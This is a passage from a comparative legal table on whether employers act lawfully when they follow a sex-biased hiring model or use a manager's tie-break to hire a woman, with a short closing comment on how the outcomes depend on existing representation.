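| Followed the model without knowing of the leaning | Uncertain, because he must prove intent or show a disparate impact | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful, though courts have not settled how the law applies to a model |
| Knew of the leaning and followed the model anyway | Probably unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
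| Had a manager confirm the tie and choose the woman to reduce the measured shortfall | Probably lawful under *Johnson* if the company had a valid plan | Lawful if national law permits it and the manager considered the man's circumstances | Lawful if proportionate and not a general policy |

In each case, the woman gets the job and the shortfall of women is the same. If women already held half of the company's engineering jobs, the manager's choice would probably also be unlawful in all three systems.
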